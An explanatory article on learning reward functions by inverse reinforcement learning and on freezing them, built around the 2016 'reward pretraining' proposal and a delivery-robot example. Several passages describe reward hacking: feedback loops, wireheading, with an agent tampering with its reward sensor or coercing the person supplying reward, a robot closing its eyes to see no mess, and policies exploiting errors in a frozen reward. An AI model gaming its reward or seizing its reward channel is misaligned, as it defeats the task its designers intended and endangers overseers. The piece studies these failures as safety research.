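# Learning a reward function in advance by inverse reinforcement learning, and what goes wrong when it is then fixed

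## The proposal to learn a reward first and then fix it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods use recordings of someone doing a task to infer what that person was trying to achieve. They produce a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. Engineers can then train a machine to collect as much of that reward as possible. If they fit the reward function before this training starts and don't change it afterwards, the machine's behaviour has no effect on the rule that scores it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggested this in a short entry headed "Reward Pretraining", one of ten tentative ideas for stopping machines from gaming their rewards. It also warned that fixing the reward means giving up the ability to learn more about it.

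### A robot crossing a park

A delivery robot has to cross a park from the west gate to the east gate. A flower bed lies on the straight line between the gates, and a paved path goes round it. In reinforcement learning, an agent, here the robot's control software, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes a state (where the robot stands, and perhaps whether the grass is wet) and takes an action (a move to a neighbouring square). The environment, which is everything the agent acts on, then supplies a new state and a reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which can name one action for each state or give a probability to each of several.

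*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), combines these parts into a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the robot reached the flower bed doesn't affect what happens next.

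Suppose the designer's reward function charges 1 for every move, charges a further 10 for a move into the flower bed, and pays 20 on arrival at the east gate. The straight route takes three moves, with rewards of −1, −11 and 19. The path takes five moves: −1 four times, then 19. To compare the two routes (trajectories, in the jargon) the agent needs a single number for each, and the usual choice is the discounted return, in which a reward *t* steps away counts for only γ to the power *t* of its face value:

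return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the path has a return of 9.03 and the straight route 4.49, so the best policy keeps to the path. Changing the discount factor alone can change which route is best. If the penalty for trampling were 4 instead of 10, an agent with γ = 1 would still take the path (15 against 13), but an agent with γ = 0.9 would go through the flowers (9.89 against 9.03), because the path's two extra moves delay the reward of 20. When outcomes are partly random, for example because the robot sometimes slips on wet grass, the agent maximises the expected return. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state onwards.

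Now suppose the designer forgets to include the flowers in the reward. The straight route then returns 13.49, and the robot flattens the flower bed every morning. The designer wrote down the wrong reward, even though the training worked correctly. Real tasks involve many things like the flower bed, and it is hard to list them all in advance. This is the main reason to learn a reward from people instead of writing one by hand.

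### Copying the gardener, or inferring what the gardener wants

For a few weeks, a gardener who knows the park could steer the robot across it by remote control. Each recorded crossing is a demonstration, a sequence of states and actions from someone doing the task.

The simplest use of such recordings is behaviour cloning. Engineers use supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the gardener's action in each recorded state, without using a reward function. This works well as long as the robot stays where the gardener drove. But a small error puts the robot slightly off the path, in a state that the recordings hardly cover, where the next error is likely to be larger. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between the training data and the states met in use covariate shift. One remedy they describe is an algorithm called DAgger. The robot drives under its own policy, the gardener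 marks the correct action for every state it reached, and engineers retrain the policy on the enlarged data, so the gardener has to remain available during training.

IRL infers a reward from the same recordings. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. From the gardener's routes, an algorithm might estimate that each move carries a small penalty and each trampled flower a large one. (The next section explains how.) This learned reward is an estimate of the true reward, which expresses what the gardener wants. If a fallen tree blocks the path, the cloned policy has no recorded detour to copy, but an agent with a good learned reward can work one out, over the lawn and round the flowers.

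The textbook's example is a driver crossing a city quickly. A cloned policy reproduces a right turn at a particular junction, while a learned reward can capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and that preference also applies on streets the driver never used. The reward may also carry over to a robot with a different body, for which the demonstrator's exact actions would be wrong. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

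The size of this advantage varies in practice. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared behaviour cloning (called supervised fine-tuning when the policy is a language model) with training on a learned reward. They trained a small language model on 4,000 demonstration answers for adult and child readers. Despite the paper's title, another model had written these answers. Excluding ties, a judge model preferred the cloned model's answers to the original model's in 79.0% of comparisons. Training the original model on the learned reward alone reached 72.1%, and cloning first and then training on the reward reached 85.8%. The learned reward therefore captured something useful in the demonstrations that cloning had missed, although with this much data it worked less well than cloning when used alone. With only 500 demonstrations, the reward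 alone did better than cloning, at 64.6% against 57.9%, though the error ranges overlapped slightly. All these results depend on the judgments of a single model.

### The entry on reward pretraining

Nothing in the park so far lets the agent affect its own reward. Amodei and colleagues offer reward pretraining as a possible defence for cases where the agent can. They do so in a discussion of reward hacking, in which an agent raises the reward it receives while the true reward falls. They list six sources of reward hacking and give two of them as examples of cases where the agent can influence its own reward function.

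One is the feedback loop. Their example is an advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type. Larger type brings more clicks, which count as more popularity, so an advert with a brief lucky spell can become permanently dominant. The park could have a similar loop. Suppose the software re-estimates every night where people like to walk, based on the wear on the grass, and rewards the robot for keeping to those places. The robot's own wheels also wear down the grass, so by the end of the month the software classes a route that only the robot has used as a popular footpath.

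The other is what Amodei and colleagues call environmental embedding. A physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, though textbooks treat it as coming from the environment. An agent that can act broadly enough could interfere with that device. For example, an agent playing a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts the score. This is usually called wireheading. They found it especially worrying where a person supplies the reward, because the agent then stands to gain from coercing or harming that person.

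The proposal takes up three sentences and includes no experiment. The designers train a fixed reward function ahead of time, by supervised learning and "divorced from interaction with the environment". The data can be states paired with rewards, as when the gardener scores a few hundred photographs of the robot around the park, or trajectories, from which IRL infers the reward. The fitting ends before the agent makes its first move, so the agent's behaviour never enters the data. The worn-grass loop therefore cannot start, and the gardener no longer sits in the park with a reward button that the agent could gain by seizing.

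The word "divorced" fits scored photographs better than IRL. Gammelli and colleagues say that most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and training a policy on the current reward. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), one of the two IRL works that Amodei and colleagues cite, likewise combines recovering the reward with optimising a policy. An agent may therefore have to act, at least in simulation, while the reward is still being learned. The proposal still works if "ahead of time" means before training the agent that people will actually use, but the separation is then less complete than the entry suggests.

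An agent can also still manipulate the inputs to a fixed reward function. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. A fixed function would reward that robot just as a changing one would. An agent able to reach the chip that stores the reward could also overwrite a fixed reward. They address that danger separately, under careful engineering, which includes isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox. Pretraining reliably removes only the route by which the agent's behaviour gets into the data used to learn the reward.

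The entry ends with a drawback. Fixing the reward "forfeits the ability to further learn the reward function", which may create other vulnerabilities. Amodei and colleagues don't name these vulnerabilities, but an earlier item in the same list strongly hints at them. There they describe ordinary reinforcement learning as a lopsided contest between a potentially powerful agent and a reward function that is "a static object that has no way of responding" when the agent games it. They suggest making the reward function an agent too, which would search for situations that the trained system rates highly but a person would rate low.

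The two ideas conflict, because pretraining leaves the reward as static as before. If the gardener never met a duck while driving, the learned reward has no sensible value for ducks, and the robot's first collision with one will not change that. Excluding the agent's behaviour from the data also excludes the evidence that would show where the reward is wrong. This is more pressing because a learned reward over a complicated space of situations may have absurdly high values somewhere, which is one of the six sources of reward hacking the paper lists. A pretrained reward can have this fault however carefully its designers shield it from the agent.

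### Pretraining a reward, freezing it, and freezing the policy

Amodei and colleagues used one phrase for both fitting the reward early and never updating it afterward. Later work often does only the first. *Pretraining* a reward refers to when the learning starts, and *freezing* it means not updating it again while a policy trains on it or operates under it.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), for instance, uses "reward pretraining" to mean choosing a good starting point for the reward. The method first clones the demonstrator's behaviour, then sets the initial reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the cloned policy gives it. Adversarial imitation learning, which trains a reward and a policy against each other, then continues from that starting point. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a reward from demonstrations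 in advance, then compared freezing it with refitting it against the policy's latest answers. The frozen version did far worse in one setting where the length of an answer counted towards the reward. This kind of refitting is called online reward learning, and it is also used with data other than demonstrations. The training method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating a policy and updating a reward model (a learned reward in the form of a neural network), which it fits to simulated choices between pairs of responses.

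Freezing the *policy* is different from freezing the reward. A robot with a frozen policy has stopped learning, so it will cross the park tomorrow by the same rule as today, even if the reward changes. A robot with a frozen reward and a policy that is still learning keeps searching for ways to score higher on that reward. Amodei and colleagues proposed this second arrangement, and nearly all the difficulties come from the continued search.

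Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested freezing the policy and freezing the reward model separately. They used seven simulated tasks, each with a way to earn reward without doing the job, such as a hidden button worth 50 points in a robot-arm task. They first fitted a reward model to rewards observed in data free of such tricks, which corresponds to the state-and-reward version of the 2016 proposal and involves no demonstrations. In the three tasks that simulate moving robots, a policy frozen after this stage did substantially worse than one that kept learning under their own safeguard. When they froze only the reward model and let the policy keep training without the safeguard, the results matched those of an agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Where the reward model contained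 errors, performance collapsed. In one run, the policy's predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance fell sharply.

Five out of seven is a respectable record for such a simple measure, and a reason to take frozen rewards seriously. The collapses are an example of exploitation, the first of two ways a frozen reward can fail. The second is that the reward can go out of date, even if the original fit had no error.

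## How inverse reinforcement learning turns demonstrations into a reward

How well a reward works once it is frozen depends first on how engineers fitted it. Demonstrations show what someone did, and an IRL algorithm needs an assumption about how people act to infer what that person wanted. The first algorithms assumed that the demonstrator always acts as well as possible. Later ones assume only that people choose better behaviour more often than worse behaviour, which changes the inferred reward.

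### Rewards that would make the demonstrator right

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took the demonstrator's policy as optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the state, and the algorithm knows the whole policy. Write a₁ for the action that the demonstrator takes in state s, and V for the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition in a few lines. Every action in s earns the same immediate reward, so that reward cancels. The demonstrated action is then best if the states it leads to are, on average, at least as valuable as those that any other action a leads to:

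Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V is a linear function of the unknown rewards, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities, one for each action not taken in each state. Standard linear programming can search for rewards that satisfy them all.

Suppose that at a fork in the park the gardener always turns onto the path and never into the flower bed, and that both squares are one move from the gate. The inequality then reduces to R(path) ≥ R(bed). Rewards of 1 and −1 satisfy it, but so do 1 and 0.99, or 0 for every square in the park. To choose among these solutions, Ng and Russell preferred the reward under which the demonstrated actions beat the next-best ones by the largest total margin. That margin could grow without limit, so the method also needs a cap on the size of each reward. Slides from Brown University (2024) list this cap along with a penalty, weighted by λ (lambda),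 that favours rewards of zero in most states. Suppose the penalty is λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, the discount factor is 0.9 and the cap is 10. Then any λ below 0.9 gives the path +10 and the bed −10, and any λ above 0.9 gives both 0. The size of the rewards therefore depends on the designer's choice of cap and λ, because the gardener's behaviour shows only which square ranks higher.

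In practice, we have only recordings of the gardener, not the gardener's whole policy. For this case, Ng and Russell estimated the values by averaging over sampled trajectories. The Brown lecturer considers their original algorithm not very practical, but an important first step.

### Matching averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding the right reward and looked for a guarantee about behaviour instead. They described each state by a short list of measurable features, φ (phi), such as whether a car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. The value of a policy π then splits into two parts:

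value of π = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = expected total of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are its discounted feature totals averaged over many runs. They depend only on behaviour, so anyone can estimate the demonstrator's from recordings. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations differ by at most ε (epsilon) and the weights have length at most 1, their expected rewards also differ by at most ε. An agent that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore does as well as the demonstrator on the true reward, even if nobody learns what that reward is.

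To find such a policy, the algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for those weights, compute its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

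At the end, the designer either picks one of the policies by hand or mixes them. Mixing means choosing a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

Suppose three routes of equal length cross the park, over 0, 1 and 2 patches of grass. The number of patches is the only feature, and recorded walkers average 0.5 patches per crossing. The first policy always takes the route with 2 patches. A weight of −1 per patch puts the walkers furthest ahead of this policy, with a margin of 1.5. The optimal policy for that weight always takes the route without grass, and it becomes the second policy. No weight now makes the walkers score higher than both policies, because the second scores higher than they do under any negative weight and the first does under any positive weight. The largest margin is therefore 0, at a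 weight of 0, and the algorithm stops. Following the second policy 75% of the time and the first 25% of the time gives an average of 0.5 patches, which matches the walkers as required.

So the loop ends with a reward of zero for everything. An engineer who froze that reward and trained a new agent on it would get an agent with no reason to avoid grass. Freezing the earlier weight of −1 would produce an agent that never steps on grass, and neither agent would behave like the walkers. Abbeel and Ng stated that their guarantees rest on matching feature expectations and that the algorithm may not recover the true reward. This is a serious limitation for reward pretraining, which keeps the reward and discards the policies made along the way.

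Gammelli and colleagues attribute such empty solutions to imperfect demonstrators, whose behavior no choice of weights can rank above every alternative. Maximum margin planning, a variant, allows some violations of the margin but penalizes them, and it requires larger margins over policies that differ more from the demonstrator's. It can therefore return a usable reward from imperfect data.

The guarantee also depends on the features. Perhaps the walkers split evenly between the first two routes and avoid the third because ducks nest beside it. The mixed policy matches their average number of patches but disturbs the ducks on a quarter of its crossings. Abbeel and Ng showed that the loss is proportional to the part of the true reward that the features miss, so it can be large if the ducks matter most.

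Their theory also gives a number of recordings that is enough even in the worst case. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, a permitted shortfall of 1% of the largest possible return, and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.2 million. Practical projects have succeeded with far fewer. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes one of the best-known early successes, in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and then used the learned reward to teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. They learned the reward first and then trained the agent, as the 2016 proposal describes.

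### Maximum entropy: better routes are more probable

The mixture of 75% and 25% is an odd description of the walkers' behavior. Nothing in the data suggests that they avoid the middle route, and an even split between the first two routes would match the average just as well. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same problem for rewards, where many different weights can lead to policies with the demonstrator's feature expectations, and uses the principle of maximum entropy to choose among them.

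Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced that solution. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Among all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrators' feature averages, they chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would build in preferences for which the data give no evidence. In the park, the 75–25 mixture has an entropy of 0.56, the even split 0.69, and the best possible distribution 0.90. When actions have certain outcomes, the best distribution always has the same form:

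P(trajectory) = exp(w · f) / Z(w)

Here f is the trajectory's feature total, so w · f is its total reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible trajectories, so the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses these formulas.

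What remains is to find the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The logarithm of one trajectory's probability is w · f − log Z(w). As w changes, the first term changes at the rate f. The second changes at the rate of the average f that the model itself predicts. Averaged over all the recordings, the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the weights, is therefore

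gradient = demonstrators' feature average − model's feature average

The weight on grass goes down if the model crosses more grass than the walkers do, and up if it crosses less. The log-likelihood is concave (*Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2020), so these updates cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

The whole calculation for the three routes fits in a table. The weight starts at 0, which makes the routes equally probable, and each step adds the gradient to the weight.

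| Weight per patch | P(0 patches) | P(1 patch) | P(2 patches) | Model average | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| −0.50 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| −0.68 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| −0.76 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| … | | | | | |
| −0.83 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 |

The solved weight is about −0.83, so each additional patch of grass makes a route 0.43 times as probable. This time the algorithm returns a definite reward, which accounts for the occasional grass crossings without implying that anyone likes grass.

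The size of the weight reflects how consistent the walkers are. If they averaged 0.1 patches, it would be about −2.4. If they never touched grass, the weight would keep falling indefinitely, because each decrease makes the recordings slightly more probable. Practical versions therefore penalize large weights or cap their size.

The agent's behaviour also depends on how engineers use the learned weight. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximises reward, will take the clean route every time under a weight of −0.83, just as it would under −2.4 or −0.01. To reproduce the walkers' average of 0.5, the agent has to be "soft", meaning that it maximises reward plus the entropy of its own choices. The ordinary agent improves on the walkers if their steps on the grass were slips. But if they stepped onto the grass to let wheelchairs pass, which the single feature can't express, the ordinary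 agent will stay on the path and block the wheelchairs.

### From three routes to a city

A real road network has too many routes to list, because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by using a two-pass calculation. The backward pass starts from the possible end states and sums exp(reward) over every path that could follow each state and each action. Dividing an action's sum by its state's sum gives the probability of that action. The forward pass begins at the start state and uses these probabilities to calculate how often the model visits each state. Multiplying these visits by the states' features and adding the results gives the model's average feature counts, and hence the gradient. Both passes have to be run again after every change in the weights.

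They tested this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, and the road map had over 300,000 segments. Twenty-two features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they fitted the weights on 20% of the remainder and tried to predict the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points. To save time, they compared each recorded route with a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives instead of every possible route.

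| Model | Average overlap with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-by-action model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant, but those over the action-by-action model, which applies the exponential rule to each turn separately, were only one or two percentage points. Suppose one road leads straight to the destination, another soon forks into two, and all three routes are equally good. The action-by-action model gives the first route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, because it divides the probability at each junction. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

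The experiment tested predictions of what drivers do. The drivers' true reward was unknown, so the experiment couldn't show whether the learned weights were correct. Nobody trained a new agent on those weights.

Ziebart and colleagues extended the exponential formula to actions with uncertain outcomes by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Given a choice between a certain reward of 0 and a coin toss between +2 and −2, the extended formula predicts that people will gamble almost four times out of five, even though the expected rewards are equal. This is because the average of exp(2) and exp(−2) is 3.8, while exp(0) is 1. A later version, maximum causal entropy, averages over the outcomes before applying the exponential, so it treats the two options as equal. Most current methods build on that version.

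### Why the reward and the policy take turns

The two passes require a map of the environment and a manageable number of states. A robot arm with a camera has neither, so an algorithm can't compute the model's average exactly. It can, however, train a policy on the current reward, let it act, and measure what it does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, write the resulting problem as a contest:

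min over r, max over π: (reward of π under r) + ε × (entropy of π) − (reward of the demonstrator under r)

The policy π is trained to score highly on the reward r. The reward update then searches for a reward that scores the demonstrator higher than that policy. Older methods run reinforcement learning to completion before each reward update, while some newer ones improve the policy by only one or a few steps between updates.

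The policy has to be current because its average is used in place of the model's average in the gradient. If engineers in the park sample crossings only once, from the starting policy with its average of 1 patch, the gradient stays at −0.5, and after ten steps the weight is −5 and still falling. With fresh samples, the gradient shrinks as the policy learns to avoid grass, and the weight settles at −0.83. Training therefore adjusts the reward in response to mistakes that the current policy makes. It provides no new evidence about mistakes that no policy has yet made, which a new agent might find after the reward is frozen.

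*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the loop in close to its simplest form. The demonstrations are recorded sequences of fraudulent payments, and one feature marks when a fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device after a rejection. The reward weights start at zero, and the policy starts as a clone of the recorded behaviour. The algorithm raises the weight of any feature that is rarer in the generated sequences than in the real ones and lowers the weight of any that is more common. It then holds the reward fixed while the policy trains on fresh samples, and repeats the process. A penalty and a hard limit keep the weights from growing too large.

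Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, brought neural networks into this loop. The network replaces the weighted sum of features, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. Z(w), the sum over all trajectories, is difficult to compute, so guided cost learning estimates it from the policy's own trajectories. It divides each trajectory's exp(reward) by the probability that the policy would produce that trajectory, which corrects for the policy visiting some trajectories more often than others. With one sample from each of the three routes, drawn from the uniform starting policy, a weight of −0.5 gives correction factors in the ratio 1 : 0.61 : 0.37. The corrected average is 0.68, the same as in the table, even though the policy is out of date.

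The correction works only if the samples include the trajectories that matter. A random sample from billions of possible arm movements would almost never include a good one, although the good ones make up most of the sum. Training the policy on the current reward moves the samples towards the good ones. Zhang and Liu (2021), in *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning via Reward Function Trained in Advance*, describe the policy as guiding the reward towards good regions of the space. They also note that the method needs an environment whose behaviour simple linear models can approximate over short stretches, and that it imitates less well than its successor, generative adversarial imitation learning.

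Ho and Ermon introduced that successor, known as GAIL, in the same year. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's state–action pairs from the policy's. The policy earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The policy has to match the demonstrator's whole pattern of visits to states and actions, rather than a few chosen averages.

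Suppose the walkers take the three routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing evenly among them. An ideal discriminator then gives a probability of 0.64 that a crossing by the clean route was made by a walker, and 0.47 and 0.23 for the other two routes. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the routes earn −0.44, −0.75 and −1.47, and the policy shifts away from the grass. Once the policy matches the walkers, the discriminator cannot distinguish its crossings from theirs, so the probability is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69 on every route.

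A fully successful run of GAIL therefore ends with a reward that no longer distinguishes grass from path. This is harmless if engineers want only the policy, but a new agent trained on that final reward would learn nothing from it. (Adversarial IRL, a related method, gives the discriminator a special form so that engineers can extract a reusable reward.) Real runs fall short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues tested two descendants of GAIL that use diffusion models, DRAIL and DIFO, and found average correlations of 0.63 and 0.68 between the learned rewards and the true ones. The discriminator therefore keeps some information about the task, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

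Another problem with the loop, Zhang and Liu point out, is that each round needs new interaction with the environment, and a half-trained policy can damage a real machine or its surroundings even when the demonstrator behaved safely. Some researchers have therefore tried to finish learning the reward before the agent acts, as called for in the 2016 entry on reward pretraining.

### Learning the reward before training a policy

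Zhang and Liu's method, MRFIL, builds a fixed reward from the disagreement among five neural networks. They trained the networks on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action, varying only the random starting values. The networks make similar predictions in situations like those in the demonstrations, and their predictions differ more elsewhere. The reward is meant to be 1 where the spread of the predictions is below a threshold and 0 where it is above. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, but the explanation beside it makes the intended meaning clear.) Learning this reward doesn't require running a policy.

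Such a reward measures familiarity, which is a poor substitute for what the demonstrator wants. If the park recordings include walkers going in both directions, a robot pacing up and down the path could earn 1 at every step without ever reaching a gate. Zhang and Liu identified a related weakness in their own analysis, arguing that a policy trained on a fixed reward alone would match the demonstrator only if the reward were very precise, which is hard to achieve without interaction. They therefore added a second term to the training objective that pulls the policy towards a clone of the demonstrator. They also pretrained the policy in a learned simulation of the environment.

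They tested MRFIL on simulated walking and running robots, with at most a million steps of interaction. It scored higher than GAIL and a more sample-efficient relative of GAIL on three robots (Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah), while GAIL did somewhat better on a fourth (Walker2D). They collected 15,000 episodes of demonstrations and trained on 70% of them. With that much data, behaviour cloning might do well without any reward, but they didn't report a comparison with cloning alone. The results show that MRFIL as a whole needs little interaction, but not how much the fixed reward contributed.

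Chen and colleagues' loop-free method, LFIRL, gets closer to recovering an actual reward in advance. It relies on the maximum entropy assumption, under which someone who knows the choice probabilities well enough can calculate the preferences directly from them, without training a policy against a series of trial rewards. In the example of the three routes, if the walkers choose with probabilities 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12, the logarithms of those probabilities are −0.48, −1.32 and −2.15. Each patch of grass lowers the logarithm by 0.83, the weight that the iterations found.

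With many steps in a row, the probabilities reveal something slightly different. Let Q(s, a) be the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and then continuing as a soft agent would, including the bonus for entropy. V(s) is the corresponding value of the state before the choice. For a soft demonstrator,

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / ε

if every action was equally likely to begin with. V(s) is the same for all the actions in a state. So when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, the slope of log π across actions equals the slope of Q divided by ε.

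To obtain that slope, Chen and colleagues first clone the demonstrator with a diffusion policy. This kind of model starts from a random action and repeatedly adjusts it until it looks like something the demonstrator would do, and its adjustments approximate the slope of log π. The reward then follows in three stages:

1. One network learns a Q whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy, with the extra condition that demonstrated actions score slightly higher than nearby alternatives. A second network computes V from Q.
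2. Slopes say nothing about whether one state is better than another, so a third network adds a correction for each state. It keeps the implied rewards small and gives a value of zero to states in which the task is over.
3. The reward is what remains of Q after subtracting the discounted value of the next state: r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

Each stage runs once, on the frozen results of the one before. Training needs no interaction with the environment, but it uses recorded trajectories from a simple reference policy as well as the demonstrations. The second stage settles by convention something that the demonstrations leave open, much as Ng and Russell's penalty did. Removing this correction made results worse across the tasks Chen and colleagues tested.

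They compared LFIRL with eight other methods on six tasks: three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and pushing a T-shaped block into place. All the methods had the same number of demonstrations on each task. The true rewards were known, so they could check the learned ones directly. LFIRL's reward had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true reward, against 0.69 for the next-best method. For ranking samples from worst to best, the figures were 0.85 and 0.76. LFIRL came first in five of the six tasks on each measure.

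For the mazes and the kitchen, they also trained a new policy on the finished reward and ran it in the original environment, where it did best or nearly best in most settings. This is direct evidence that a reward learned from demonstrations alone and finished before the agent starts training can support good behaviour, at least in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

Including the time to train the diffusion policy, LFIRL took 41% to 69% less time than the fastest rival on each task. In the smallest maze it took 0.43 hours, compared with 1.38 for the fastest rival. These times appear to cover only learning the reward. A user still has to train a policy on that reward, whereas most of the loop methods produce a policy while learning the reward. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues cut the demonstrations to a half and then a quarter. The method learns from actions near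 the demonstrated ones, so with fewer demonstrations it has to extrapolate across wider gaps.

The co-pretraining method from the previous section, CoPT-AIL, uses the same logarithm more simply, as the cloned policy's starting reward for the adversarial loop. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* justifies this with an identity for a soft demonstrator, written here for a task of fixed length without discounting:

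log π(a | s) = r(s, a) − V(s) + expected V(s′)

Along a trajectory, the V that one step adds is the V that the next step subtracts. Over the whole trajectory nearly everything cancels, and only the value of the starting state remains. The log-probability therefore ranks policies exactly as the true reward would, although its value at any single step may be quite different. (Researchers call this a shaped reward.)

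Xu and colleagues, who designed the method, wanted to explain why starting the adversarial loop from a cloned policy usually helps very little, because the policy gets worse in the first rounds. Their analysis splits the loop's shortfall into several parts, including one from the initial policy and one from the initial reward. Cloning reduces the first, but a randomly initialised reward changes even a good policy in random directions until the reward has learned enough. Pretraining the reward shrinks the second part in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The benefit is greatest early on, because the initial reward's error matters less as the rounds accumulate. It is smaller if the clone often reaches states that the demonstrator rarely visits. The proof covers only problems small enough to list every state and action in a table.

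They tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from an agent trained on the true reward and three runs per task. It learned at least as fast as the earlier methods on all eight. On four, including making a one-legged robot stand and hop, it came close to the demonstrator's performance with far less interaction. Pretraining only the policy was about as fast as no pretraining and sometimes unstable, so the gain seems to come from pretraining the reward.

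Xu and colleagues kept updating the pretrained reward, and their formula implies that freezing it would achieve little. When the reward equals log π, the best soft policy is π itself, so a soft agent trained on the frozen reward would reproduce the cloned policy, including its errors in states that the demonstrations hardly cover. In this method, the information beyond cloning comes from the later updates, which compare the demonstrations with what the policy does in the environment.

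## What demonstrations leave undetermined

The three-route example gave a definite weight because the reward could depend only on the number of grass patches. If a reward can instead assign a separate number to every square and every move, infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrations, even if an observer knows exactly how often the gardener takes each turning. Some differences between these rewards never matter, but others start to matter when something in the park changes, and a reward fixed in advance is no longer being updated by then.

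### Different rewards, same behaviour

The basic result came from research on the small extra rewards that engineers often add to speed up an agent's learning. These rewards can backfire. Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres and earned the reward on part of every lap.

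Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential. Then add this amount to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Without discounting, a move to a higher potential earns exactly what the move back costs, so a full circle earns nothing. More generally, the potentials cancel along a trajectory, as the values did for CoPT-AIL's starting reward, and only the first one is left over:

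return with shaping = Σ γᵗ [Rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)]
= Σ γᵗ Rₜ − Φ(s₀)

The potential has to be zero wherever the task ends. All trajectories from the same start then lose the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The delivery robot's path had a return of 9.03, and the straight route through the flowers had 4.49. A potential of 5 at the west gate lowers these to 4.03 and −0.51, whatever the potentials in between, so the path's return is still 4.54 higher. Ng and colleagues also proved that, if the engineer knows nothing more about the environment, the only changes to a reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy are multiplying it by a positive number and adding shaping of this form.

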